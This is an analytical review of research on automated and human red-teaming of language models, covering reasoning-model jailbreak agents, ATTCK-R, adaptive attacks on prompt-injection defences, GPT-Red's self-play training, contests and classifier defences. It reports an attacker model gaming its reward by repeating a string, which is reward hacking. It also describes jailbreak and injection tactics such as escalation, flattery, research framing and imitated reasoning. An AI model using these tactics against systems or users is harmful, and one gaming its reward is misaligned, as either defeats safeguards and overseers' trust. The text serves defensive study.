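In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) replaced the human attackers with reasoning models. These models work through a problem in a draft before they answer, and the attacker can plan there because the target does not see the draft. The four attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B.

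Each attacker received an instruction containing one of 70 forbidden requests, then talked with a target for ten turns without human help. The nine targets included GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. These targets saw the whole conversation, unlike the targets in PAIR, which see each prompt without the earlier ones. The experiment produced 2,520 conversations and 25,200 replies. Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

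Hagendorff and colleagues report an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests received the highest score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. This is not the share of conversations that succeeded. If every conversation had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 9.4% would be enough to produce that rate. The share of individual replies that received the highest score ranged from 2.31% for requests about drugs to 7.89% for those about cybercrime. These percentages understate how often whole conversations succeeded because they include replies to small talk at the start.

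The results varied greatly by attacker:

| Attacker | Requests with a top score on at least one target | Average harm score | Refusals from targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 1.85 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.14% | 2.19 | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% | 1.70 | 801 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.86% | 0.55 | 2,003 |

Results varied just as much by target. At least one attacker got a top score on 90% of requests from DeepSeek-V3, 61.43% from GPT-4o, 34.29% from o4-mini and 2.86%, or two requests, from Claude 4 Sonnet. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), gives 95% confidence intervals of 80.8% to 95.1% for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.8% to 9.8% for Claude, so the choice of requests is very unlikely to explain the difference. The developer's safety work evidently made a large difference against the same attackers.

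When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the requests directly, the targets rarely produced anything harmful. DeepSeek-V3 received the most top harm scores, on 4.28% of requests. The conversations must therefore have contributed most of the attackers' success. But each target received a request directly only once, while the four attackers together had 40 turns to get a harmful answer to it. The researchers did not test rewording the requests in a single message, which would have shown how much of the increase in harmful answers required a conversation.

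Hagendorff and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as an attacker. Only 4 of the 900 replies to it received the top score, and the researchers conclude that advanced reasoning is essential. One model is weak support for such a general claim. DeepSeek-V3's conversations had an average harm score of 0.885, higher than the 0.55 for the reasoning model Qwen3 235B, although DeepSeek-V3 attempted only a random sample of the requests.

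Hagendorff and colleagues describe an "alignment regression", in which more capable models become better at undermining other models' safeguards. In their experiment, some reasoning models could do this without special training, which lowers the skill an attacker needs. The experiment does not show a trend, because it did not compare successive generations of attackers, and the most resistant target was itself a recent model.

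On 100 sampled replies, the judges' average scores closely matched those of the three researchers. But the researchers could not check whether most of the answers were correct, so an answer with a top score looked detailed and usable but might not work.

### The models used tactics that people had suggested

Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the tactics in the attackers' messages, using categories that research assistants had developed mostly by reading a sample of the conversations. Flattery or attempts to build rapport appeared in 84.75% of cases, an educational or research purpose in 68.56%, and a hypothetical situation in 65.67%. Many messages combined several of these.

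People use the same tactics. The novices in Yu and colleagues' experiment and most of the students who attacked Minerva-7B claimed innocent purposes, and fictional scenes are common in the forum collections. Rapport is harder to find in a collection of single prompts, because building it usually takes a conversation. One of Li and colleagues' red teamers mentioned acting as a model's friend, but found it worked less well on DERTA than on earlier versions of Llama.

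This resemblance is weak evidence that the models invented human-like tactics independently, because the instruction already contained most of them. It included advice to build rapport, use educational framing and hypothetical scenarios, and begin with harmless requests before escalating. Hagendorff and colleagues found little creativity beyond this advice. When they gave the attacker only a brief order to jailbreak the target, it did not appear able to succeed. The models carried out the attacks on their own, but they used an instruction that people had refined through extensive testing.

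Dense technical language appeared in 44.42% of cases. It is the most likely example of something the attackers added themselves, because it was not among the suggested tactics. It may have been accidental, since reasoning models often write at length and the messages with technical jargon averaged 532 tokens.

The percentages also measure how often the attackers used a tactic, not how well it worked. In Meincke and colleagues' experiments, flattery helped far less than starting with a smaller request. Most of the attackers' success could therefore have come from escalation, which the classification could not detect because it labelled each message separately.

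### How attacker models failed

The four attackers had different weaknesses. DeepSeek-R1 often obtained a harmful answer and then refused to continue, citing ethical or safety concerns. At other times it only summarised what the target had written. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to thank the target and stop asking after one harmful answer. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail, which explains why it had the highest average harm score even though DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on slightly more requests.

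Qwen3 235B was instructed to hide its plan from the target but often revealed it by listing the questions it would ask or explaining its strategy, and the target would then refuse. It also confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak it was supposed to carry out. Gemini provoked the fewest refusals but succeeded on fewer requests than DeepSeek-R1 or Grok, so avoiding a refusal was not enough to get a detailed answer.

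Safety training can also make a model refuse to act as an attacker. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong models usually refuse to help with jailbreaking but can be turned into attackers. The best of these attackers did as well as expert human red teamers against GPT-4o.

Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026), in *ATTCK-R*, found that refusals by attacker models were a serious practical obstacle. Of the attacker models they evaluated, only the Qwen-3 family consistently complied with all the requests. Llama-3.3-70B produced usable attacks for only 16% to 21% of 100 goals, depending on the target, and most of those attacks were weak.

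Llama refused in two ways. Sometimes it declined openly and ignored the required output format, so the program could not continue. Other times it filled in every field correctly but never wrote a real attack, and the two models had a long, harmless exchange. A program can enforce the format, but Rahman and colleagues could not eliminate the harmless exchanges by changing the instructions. Counting these exchanges as failed jailbreaks would make the target look safer than it was.

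Qwen3 was the weakest attacker in one study and the only usable model family in the other. The studies used different versions of Qwen3, and a model can be willing to write attacks without being good at it. The design may also matter. ATTCK-R has the attacker write its plan and its next message in separate fields and sends only the message to the target, so the attacker is less likely to reveal its plan by accident.

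### Newer targets and newly discovered tactics

ATTCK-R is an automated multi-turn attacker that keeps written notes on each conversation, including how much progress it has made and how cooperative the target has been. It also keeps a library of tactics, which it updates after each run. A conversation lasts up to eight turns. If it fails, the system returns to a promising earlier turn instead of starting again, and it can retry up to three times. The turn it returns to is meant to be

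*t*\* = argmax ρᵢ, subject to *r*ᵢ ≥ ε,

where ρᵢ is the progress made by turn *i*, *r*ᵢ is the target's cooperativeness at that turn, and ε is the lowest acceptable cooperativeness. Suppose the progress scores for three turns are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the cooperativeness scores are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, and ε is 0.5. The system returns to turn 2. In the banana example, that might be the turn where the target described the peel, just before a blunt question made it wary. In practice, a language model estimates the scores and picks the turn, so the formula describes the goal and not an exact calculation.

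Rahman and colleagues tested eight open models and GPT-5.5, each with a safety prompt (standing instructions about what to refuse). They compared ATTCK-R with several earlier systems, including GALA.

| Targets and requests | GALA, no safety prompt | GALA, safety prompt | ATTCK-R, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, JailbreakBench (average) | 89.6% | 60.8% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.5, JailbreakBench | 79% | 55% | 61% |
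| GPT-5.5, HarmBench | 86% | 58% | 60% |

The safety prompt reduced GALA's success on every target, but GPT-5.5 still gave a severely harmful answer to about three in five requests under ATTCK-R. A safety prompt alone is therefore inadequate even for a recent commercial model. Rahman and colleagues did not test separate classifiers that screen messages, so their results do not show how often the attack would work on a commercial service that uses them. Hagendorff and colleagues had better results when they added a safety reminder to every incoming message, with only 5 of 900 messages from DeepSeek-R1 succeeding. But that figure counts individual messages on ten requests, so it is not comparable with success rates per request.

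ATTCK-R's lead over GALA is less certain. On HarmBench requests to GPT-5.5, ATTCK-R led by two percentage points, which is less than the margin of about 2.5 points that Rahman and colleagues allow for judging errors. ATTCK-R also used about 53,200 tokens per conversation and GALA used 32,000, so GALA could have made about 1.7 times as many attempts with the same number of tokens.

The judge adds further uncertainty. Two annotators checked whether it could recognise any policy violation, but never resolved their disagreements about severity. An attack counts as successful only if the violation is severe. Rahman and colleagues estimate that the judge wrongly reports a severe violation about 5% of the time. If that rate applied independently to every reply, eight harmless replies would produce at least one false success about 34% of the time. The paper's estimate that roughly 95% of its successes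 are genuine may therefore be too high.

Of ATTCK-R's three main components, the tactic library raised the success rate most. The system began with 12 tactics from pilot experiments. Six of the eight most common tactics in the final libraries, across 24 pairings of attacker and target, were among those 12. All six share names with tactics on Li and colleagues' list. The two new ones, "Progressive Context Anchoring" and "Incremental Context Framing", appear from their names to be versions of gradual escalation.

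Request framing was in the library for every pairing, even though the safety prompt told targets to ignore claims that a request was hypothetical, for research or part of a role play. A tactic's presence in the library does not prove that it caused a success, but the overall results suggest that the warning did not reliably stop these excuses from working.

New tactics soon became rare during the runs. Rahman and colleagues interpret this as convergence on a stable set of effective attacks. But the slowdown does not show that few tactics remain to be found, because the system rejects new tactics that are too similar to those it already has, and its attackers may have been unable to generate others.

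Some of the discoveries are not really tactics. Rahman and colleagues list four that each appeared for only one target, all from their smallest attacker model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. One of them, "Phishing-Based Vulnerability Exploitation", describes breaking into voting systems, which is something an attacker might request rather than a way to persuade a model to answer.

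## People and automated attackers on the same targets

Li and colleagues' experts broke defences that had resisted most automated attacks, but the experts could hold conversations while the programs sent single messages. Three later studies tested people and automated attackers on the same targets, with conflicting results. In one, scripts outperformed hand-typed prompts on a practice website. In another, a crowd of contestants outperformed a search program, and in the third, a model OpenAI trained as an attacker outperformed contestants. Much of the disagreement comes from how each study counted people's successes.

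### Scripts and hand-typed prompts on Crucible

Crucible is a free website where people practise attacking AI systems. Dreadnode, the security company that runs it, logged 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) uses these logs to compare automated and manual attacks.

In most of the challenges, the user has to get a model to reveal a secret, such as a string in its instructions or a database entry. The tasks are therefore closer to prompt injection than to requests for forbidden information. Users can type into a chat window or send messages from a program, for which Crucible supplies sample code.

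Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. Mulla and colleagues' main figures instead treat all of one user's work on one challenge as a single case, which succeeds if the user ever solves the challenge. Cases with at least some automation succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for cases in which the user typed everything by hand. Of the 347 cases with automation, 160 were fully automated, and 76.9% of those succeeded. The other 187 mixed scripts with hand-typed prompts, and 63.1% of those succeeded. The paper describes the share that involved automation, 5.2%, as a share of users in one place and of attacks in another, but it matches the share of cases (347 of 6,627).

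Hand-typed prompts had the higher success rate on five challenges:

| Challenge | Task | By hand | With automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| extractor | Get protected information out of the model | 33% | 27% |
| whatistheflag3 | Get a secret string out of the model's instructions | 51% | 50% |
| squeeze2 | Get a secret despite a limit on the length of replies | 57% | 50% |
| squeeze3 | As for squeeze2 | 9% | 0% |
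| librarian | Reach protected entries in a database | 41% | 25% |

These differences are based on very few automated cases. Only about four users automated any of their work on librarian, and one more success among them would have reversed the result. Mulla and colleagues suggest that automation suits systematic searching, while people do better when a challenge calls for creative reasoning. The individual challenges don't fit this pattern well. Popcorn is a database challenge much like librarian, yet all 11 users who solved it had automated some of their work.

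People who succeeded by hand were also faster, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated attacks. But someone who can solve a challenge in two minutes has no reason to write a script, so nearly all the quick successes would have been manual anyway.

The same self-selection means the success rates can't show whether automation itself helped. Users chose whether to automate, and those who did could program and may have been more determined. They also made far more attempts, averaging 472.5 per automated session compared with 8 per manual session. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, 8 attempts would produce at least one success about 15% of the time, and 472 almost always would.

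How the researchers sorted the sessions probably widens the gap in success rates between automated and manual attacks. Their initial rules labelled sessions with more than 1,000 messages as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. A classifier and two language models helped sort less obvious cases. A session abandoned after three messages would therefore count as a manual failure, while one that mixed both methods counts as automated even if a hand-typed prompt finally worked.

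The choice of challenges explains little of the gap between automated and manual success rates. If the users who automated had succeeded at the manual rate on each challenge they tried, they would have solved about 48%, nearly the same as the overall manual rate. The gap must come mostly from who these users were, how many attempts they made, how the researchers sorted them, or some other advantage of automation. The logs aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. The targets were also weak by later standards, because most challenges ran on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

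### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) compared people with a much stronger kind of automation. They argue that many published defences look effective only because their developers tested them with fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs on a small budget. A real attacker would study the defence and adapt to it.

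The researchers tested 12 defences of four kinds. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some use a separate model as a filter, and the rest run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. The researchers tested only two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks, and the other ten against prompt injections.

The automated attacks all propose candidates, score them, select the best and use those to produce the next batch. The researchers ran this loop in three ways:

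- In the reinforcement learning version, an attacker model without safety training gets five tries per session to break the defended system. It runs 32 sessions for each task, and training then updates its weights.
- In the search version, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attacks and a critic model scores the results from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries to the target.
- The gradient version uses the target's parameters to choose words. The researchers considered such methods unreliable and used this one only on RPO.

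For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported rates near zero. On HarmBench's harmful requests, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. The attacker received numerical scores based partly on the target's internal probabilities, which a person typing into a chat window would not have.

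The researchers tested eight of the ten prompt injection defences on 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent reads material that an attacker has tampered with. For seven of the eight, the table compares the adaptive search with a fixed attack from the benchmark.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
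| Spotlighting (instructions) | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (instructions) | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 71% |

A developer who tested only with the fixed attack would have concluded that PIGuard and MELON were perfect. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of defence. The search succeeded less often against GPT-5 Mini with no defence than against Gemini 2.5 Pro with any defence except PIGuard.

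The results do not mean that every defence fails. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted material, because the attack could not have succeeded against them in most of the tasks tested. Such systems can handle only some kinds of work.

The automated attackers also needed supervision. One learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

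### A crowd against a search program

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, and between them they beat all 40 challenges. Contestants wrote text for an AI agent to read and watched what it did next. Shorter successful attacks earned more points, which encouraged people to keep refining them. The organisers disguised the models' names and did not tell contestants that a defence might be present.

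The contest and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in each. The search attack succeeded in 20 (69%), with up to 800 queries per scenario. That rate is lower than most of the search rates in the table, probably in part because the shared scenarios included GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini.

The comparison favours the crowd, because a scenario counted as broken if anyone broke it, while the search was run only once. The search's results varied widely between runs, so the researchers expect that several independent runs would have done much better. Most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, which suggests that restarting would have helped more than continuing.

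Individuals did less well. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two contestants did worse than the search. Even this comparison is rough, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

Success rates per submission are even less reliable as a measure of human ability. The organisers also ran each defended scenario without the defence. On five of six models, contestants succeeded more often with the PromptGuard filter than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 23.8% with the filter and 9.3% without. A filter is unlikely to make a model easier to attack, so it is more likely that different people attempted the two versions, or that people practised on one before trying the other.

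The researchers noticed no completely new strategy in the search program's attacks. The program had varied and combined tactics already in the research literature or online. It added persistence, which is also the most likely reason automation succeeded on Crucible.

### Training GPT-Red through self-play

OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, is a language model trained to attack other language models. In self-play, an attacker and a defender train at the same time, so each faces a stronger opponent as the other improves. As *GPT-Red* describes it, each round works as follows:

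1. Choose a task, a defender model and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking a password.
2. Show the attacker some information about the task, usually including the user's latest request, and the one place it may edit, such as an email or part of a web page.
3. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender, read the results and submit a final version.
4. Check that the attack follows the rules. If it does not, the attacker earns nothing.
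5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue with its task.
6. Reward both models according to the result, and update them.

The attacker earns a reward if a valid attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task. Suppose the defender is ordering groceries, and the attacker may edit one product review to try to get a banana added to the basket. The attacker wins if the banana is added, and the defender wins if it completes the order without the banana. Abandoning the order would stop the attack but earn the defender no reward, which discourages over-refusal.

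OpenAI made most of the training environments by converting ordinary tasks it already used to train its models, including web browsing, email and calendars, coding, and calls to other software. In some environments, the attacker has to hide its instructions in an image. Others test whether a user's message can override the developer's instructions, for example by getting the model to reveal a PIN.

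A smaller part of the training covers jailbreaks in the usual sense. A scoring guide measures how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or answering safely. OpenAI rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a translation, since the answer would give the user nothing new.

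When the attacker trained against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow set of tricks, as the attackers in Perez and colleagues' 2022 study had. OpenAI therefore used many defenders with different weaknesses. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular flaws. OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, using about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of its recent commercial models.

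In a side experiment, OpenAI tested whether an attacker benefits from reading the target's replies. The attacker was a model without refusal training, and OpenAI did not train it further. With the same number of queries, it succeeded more often when it revised its attacks than when it made independent attempts, especially when it had many queries. Hu and colleagues had found the opposite for PAIR and TAP with a much smaller attacker model. The tasks differed, but both results fit the idea that revision helps only if the attacker is capable enough to learn from its failures.

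### What 84% against 13% compares

OpenAI reports in its announcement of *GPT-Red* that the model found successful attacks in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. The scenarios come from a late 2025 contest that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The security company Gray Swan ran the contest with several AI developers and government institutes, and offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios.

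In most scenarios, an attack had to make an agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user. Contestants could see the conversation so far and the exact action they had to cause. They could also try an attack and read the agent's reply before submitting the attack for judging. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

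OpenAI built its own copy of the scenarios and had GPT-Red write new attacks on GPT-5.1. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals, but it could test its drafts on GPT-5.1. The contestants had split their attempts among 13 models whose names were hidden. GPT-5.1 was added only for the last part of the contest and received fewer attempts than the other models. It is also unclear whether GPT-Red's attacks had to stay hidden from the user.

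The human figure of 13% on GPT-5.1 is probably an average, not the share of scenarios that at least one person broke. The paper calls it an average attack success rate. In the original contest, Claude Opus 4.5 had the fewest broken scenarios, at 35.1%, but GPT-5.1 would have had fewer if people had collectively broken only 13% of its scenarios. The paper also reports that GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without testing it.

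The comparison of 84% with 13% therefore appears to be between a specialised attacker that can test its drafts and a typical human attack. Nasr and colleagues did nearly the opposite, comparing the best result from hundreds of people with one run of the program. Counting people collectively would narrow GPT-Red's lead, though it might still be ahead. OpenAI adds that the result does not mean GPT-Red is universally better than people, who may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not try.

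GPT-Red also worked outside these scenarios. It attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut an item's price to $0.50, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 as well, and cancel another customer's order. In a separate test of ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones.

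### GPT-5.6 after training against GPT-Red

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. It trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back some whole datasets and the entire area of agentic coding. The results depend heavily on the test:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
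| GPT-Red's new attacks in the contest scenarios | Under 4% |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | 4.1% |
| A selection of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Under 23% |
| The hardest held-out attacks and datasets | 11% to just under 50% |

The figure for the strongest attacks comes from MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, which also reports that more than 90% of the same attacks had worked on GPT-5. The improvement was even larger for attacks that imitate the model's reasoning, since 94.8% of them had succeeded against GPT-5.1. OpenAI found no loss of general ability, and its over-refusal tests suggest that GPT-5.6 did not become safer simply by refusing more.

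Prompt injections still get through. Even at a 4% success rate, at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed about 56% of the time. Some of the failures on the hardest tests may be labelling errors, which OpenAI says make a perfect score impossible on some of those tests. But most of these tests use attacks from GPT-Red or related attackers, and GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red, so a different attacker might have found other weaknesses.

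OpenAI also reran the human attacks from the 2025 contest, and none of them truly worked on GPT-5.6. This is limited evidence of robustness, because Nasr and colleagues found that testing against a fixed set of old attacks can be misleading. A new contest in which people could adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6 would be more informative.

All these figures concern prompt injection. GPT-Red had less training on image-based attacks, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, and OpenAI plans to train it further on all three. MIT Technology Review reports that GPT-Red is not good at attacks that require a back-and-forth conversation, which Li and colleagues' experts relied on. The 84% result is therefore not evidence that GPT-Red would beat skilled people at jailbreaking a chatbot.

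It is also unclear whether GPT-Red discovers attacks before people do. OpenAI credited GPT-Red with discovering an attack that imitates a model's reasoning. After MIT Technology Review published its story, an outside team told the magazine that it had developed a very similar attack around the same time for a hacking event. OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had found its version before the team first described theirs, and updated its paper to acknowledge the team's work. Human contestants were also using the tactic in late 2025. It succeeded in 4.3% of attempts, the highest rate among the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified.

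### Agents that run a whole campaign

GPT-Red writes attacks, but a red-teaming exercise also involves choosing targets and methods, running the tests and reporting the results. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that Dreadnode built for this work. A person states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent picks from more than 45 attack methods, including PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzzer, and more than 450 ways of altering a prompt. It then writes and runs the necessary program, has the replies scored, and sorts the findings by severity. The person can then ask it to try another method on the same target.

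In a test on Meta's open model Llama Scout, one person used the agent to run 674 attacks on 68 goals without writing any code. About 85% succeeded. The test took roughly three hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*. Two of the three attack methods succeeded every time. Among the alterations, assigning the model a persona also worked every time, while encoding the request worked 75% of the time.

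The test shows that an agent can save a lot of labour. Dheekonda and colleagues say that it compresses weeks of work into hours, but they did not have a human team do the same job for comparison. The test had other limits, since Llama Scout is a mid-size model from April 2025 and Kimi 2.5 served as both attacker and judge. A full assessment covering every method and kind of harm would take days.

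Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, at social engineering that depends on context, and in areas with few earlier attacks to learn from. The agent also sometimes refuses because its underlying model classifies the goal as harmful. Someone has to decide which findings matter. The test produced 232 findings marked critical, and some such findings may reflect scoring errors or pose little risk in a particular product.

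### Why human contests continue

In October 2026, Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injections. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. The organisers planned to release new scenarios every week until November 2. The rules require a person to direct each AI agent being tested, and bar anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves.

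New contests are useful partly because old attacks lose their value as tests. Dziemian and colleagues hope to repeat their contest every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. NIST, the US standards agency, calls such competitions a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack.

Finding people to enter Gray Swan's jailbreaking contests has become harder. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that when the contests began in 2024, clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. The most successful was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent now takes more technical skill, and fewer people are both able and willing to do it. The company has added exercises for beginners, and its *Latest News* presents the new contest as a way to find red teamers from all backgrounds. Gray Swan sells security services, so it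 benefits from a large supply of testers, but its account fits the low success rates in the 2025 contest.

A few exceptional people can also matter more than the average suggests. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. Four of the families were each written entirely by a different contestant. The largest of the five worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Developers most need to hear from such people, but an average over all contestants, like OpenAI's 13%, doesn't reveal them.

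OpenAI still uses human red teamers, who sometimes find attacks that GPT-Red misses. According to MIT Technology Review, the company has begun giving GPT-Red an attack that a person invented and asking it for every variation, much as GPTFuzzer began with human-written templates.

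## Defences built from what attackers do

Developers train their models on known attacks but rarely publish the training data. *WildTeaming at Scale*, whose system collects jailbreak tactics from chat logs, also introduced WildJailbreak, a public training set of about 262,000 prompts, each with the answer a model should learn to give.

| Kind of prompt | Number | What it contains | Answer to learn |
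|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | A forbidden request, asked openly | A refusal with an explanation |
| Plain harmless | 50,050 | An innocent question with alarming words or a sensitive subject | A helpful answer |
| Disguised harmful | 82,728 | A forbidden request rewritten with two to seven tactics | The refusal given to the plain version |
| Disguised harmless | 78,706 | An innocent question rewritten with the same kinds of tactics | A helpful answer |

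The harmless lookalikes are meant to prevent over-refusal. In the banana example, a harmful prompt might use a story about a grocer to get the fruit's name, while a harmless one might use a similar story to ask about apples. A model that refused every story about a grocer would wrongly refuse the second prompt, so it has to learn to tell the requests apart.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 ordinary examples, with all refusals removed, and 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak. They also trained versions of the model without some of the four kinds of WildJailbreak examples.

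| Safety data | Plain HarmBench requests that succeeded | DAN prompts that succeeded | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | Disguised harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Harmful prompts only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Plain prompts only | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised prompts only | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |

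The model trained only on harmful prompts refused 136 of the 250 disguised harmless prompts, while the model trained on all four kinds refused four. Training on plain examples alone gave little protection against disguised attacks. Training on the full set hardly affected general ability, and the win rate on one chat benchmark fell from 75.9% to 74.6%.

The DAN column is the best test of robustness, because those prompts came from human jailbreakers and not from WildTeaming. The model trained only on harmful prompts did much worse on them than the one trained on all four kinds, so the harmless lookalikes may have improved security as well as reducing over-refusal. Perhaps they kept the model from relying on the style of WildTeaming's attacks. In *Attack Atlas*, Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues (2024) warn of a similar problem with filters. Many examples in one type of attack dataset begin with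 nearly the same phrase, so a filter can learn to detect the phrase instead of the intent.

These tests used fixed lists of attacks on a small model from 2023. Nobody tried to adapt an attack to the newly trained model. Nasr and colleagues later broke most of the defences they tested by adapting attacks to each defence.

### Training classifiers from written rules

Anthropic's approach adds separate classifiers around the model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company produces training data for them:

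1. Researchers write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. For chemical weapons, it blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals and allows explanations of school chemistry.
2. A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Automated tools translate and paraphrase this material and rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks.
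4. A model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks, including some that take several turns.
5. The classifiers train on all of this, together with a large pool of harmless material.

When a new danger appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new data, without waiting to collect real attacks.

One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the answer as the model writes it. After every token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. In the banana example, it might cut off the model partway through describing the peel, before the name appeared.

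Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer of defence contributed, using a sample of prompts that people had written to beat the whole system. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against a model with no safety training, and 14% against one with ordinary safety training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

### What the bounty programmes found

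Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, meaning a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert cannot easily tell whether an answer is right. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, they would get all ten only about 0.6% of the time. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model to argue that partial protection can still prevent much of the harm. But real steps are not independent, and an attacker may be able to fill gaps from other sources.

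In the first bounty programme, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. They had to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports contained answers that counted for all ten. In many of the best reports, participants had exploited the scoring, either by rewording a question until it was almost harmless or by drawing out long answers that scored points through their length.

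The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make it useless as a product. Anthropic then built a version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. In automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The new version raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant, though it was more noticeable on chemistry questions.

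A public demonstration in February 2025 was a harder test of this approach. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the same research, 339 people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The first to finish was Valen Tagliabue, the jailbreaker who specialises in emotional manipulation.

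Anthropic points out that participants could check their answers with an automatic grader, which a real attacker would not have, and that it left the classifiers unchanged all week. Both conditions made the attackers' job easier. But the demonstration lasted only a week, a deadline that a real attacker would not face.

### A cheaper second generation

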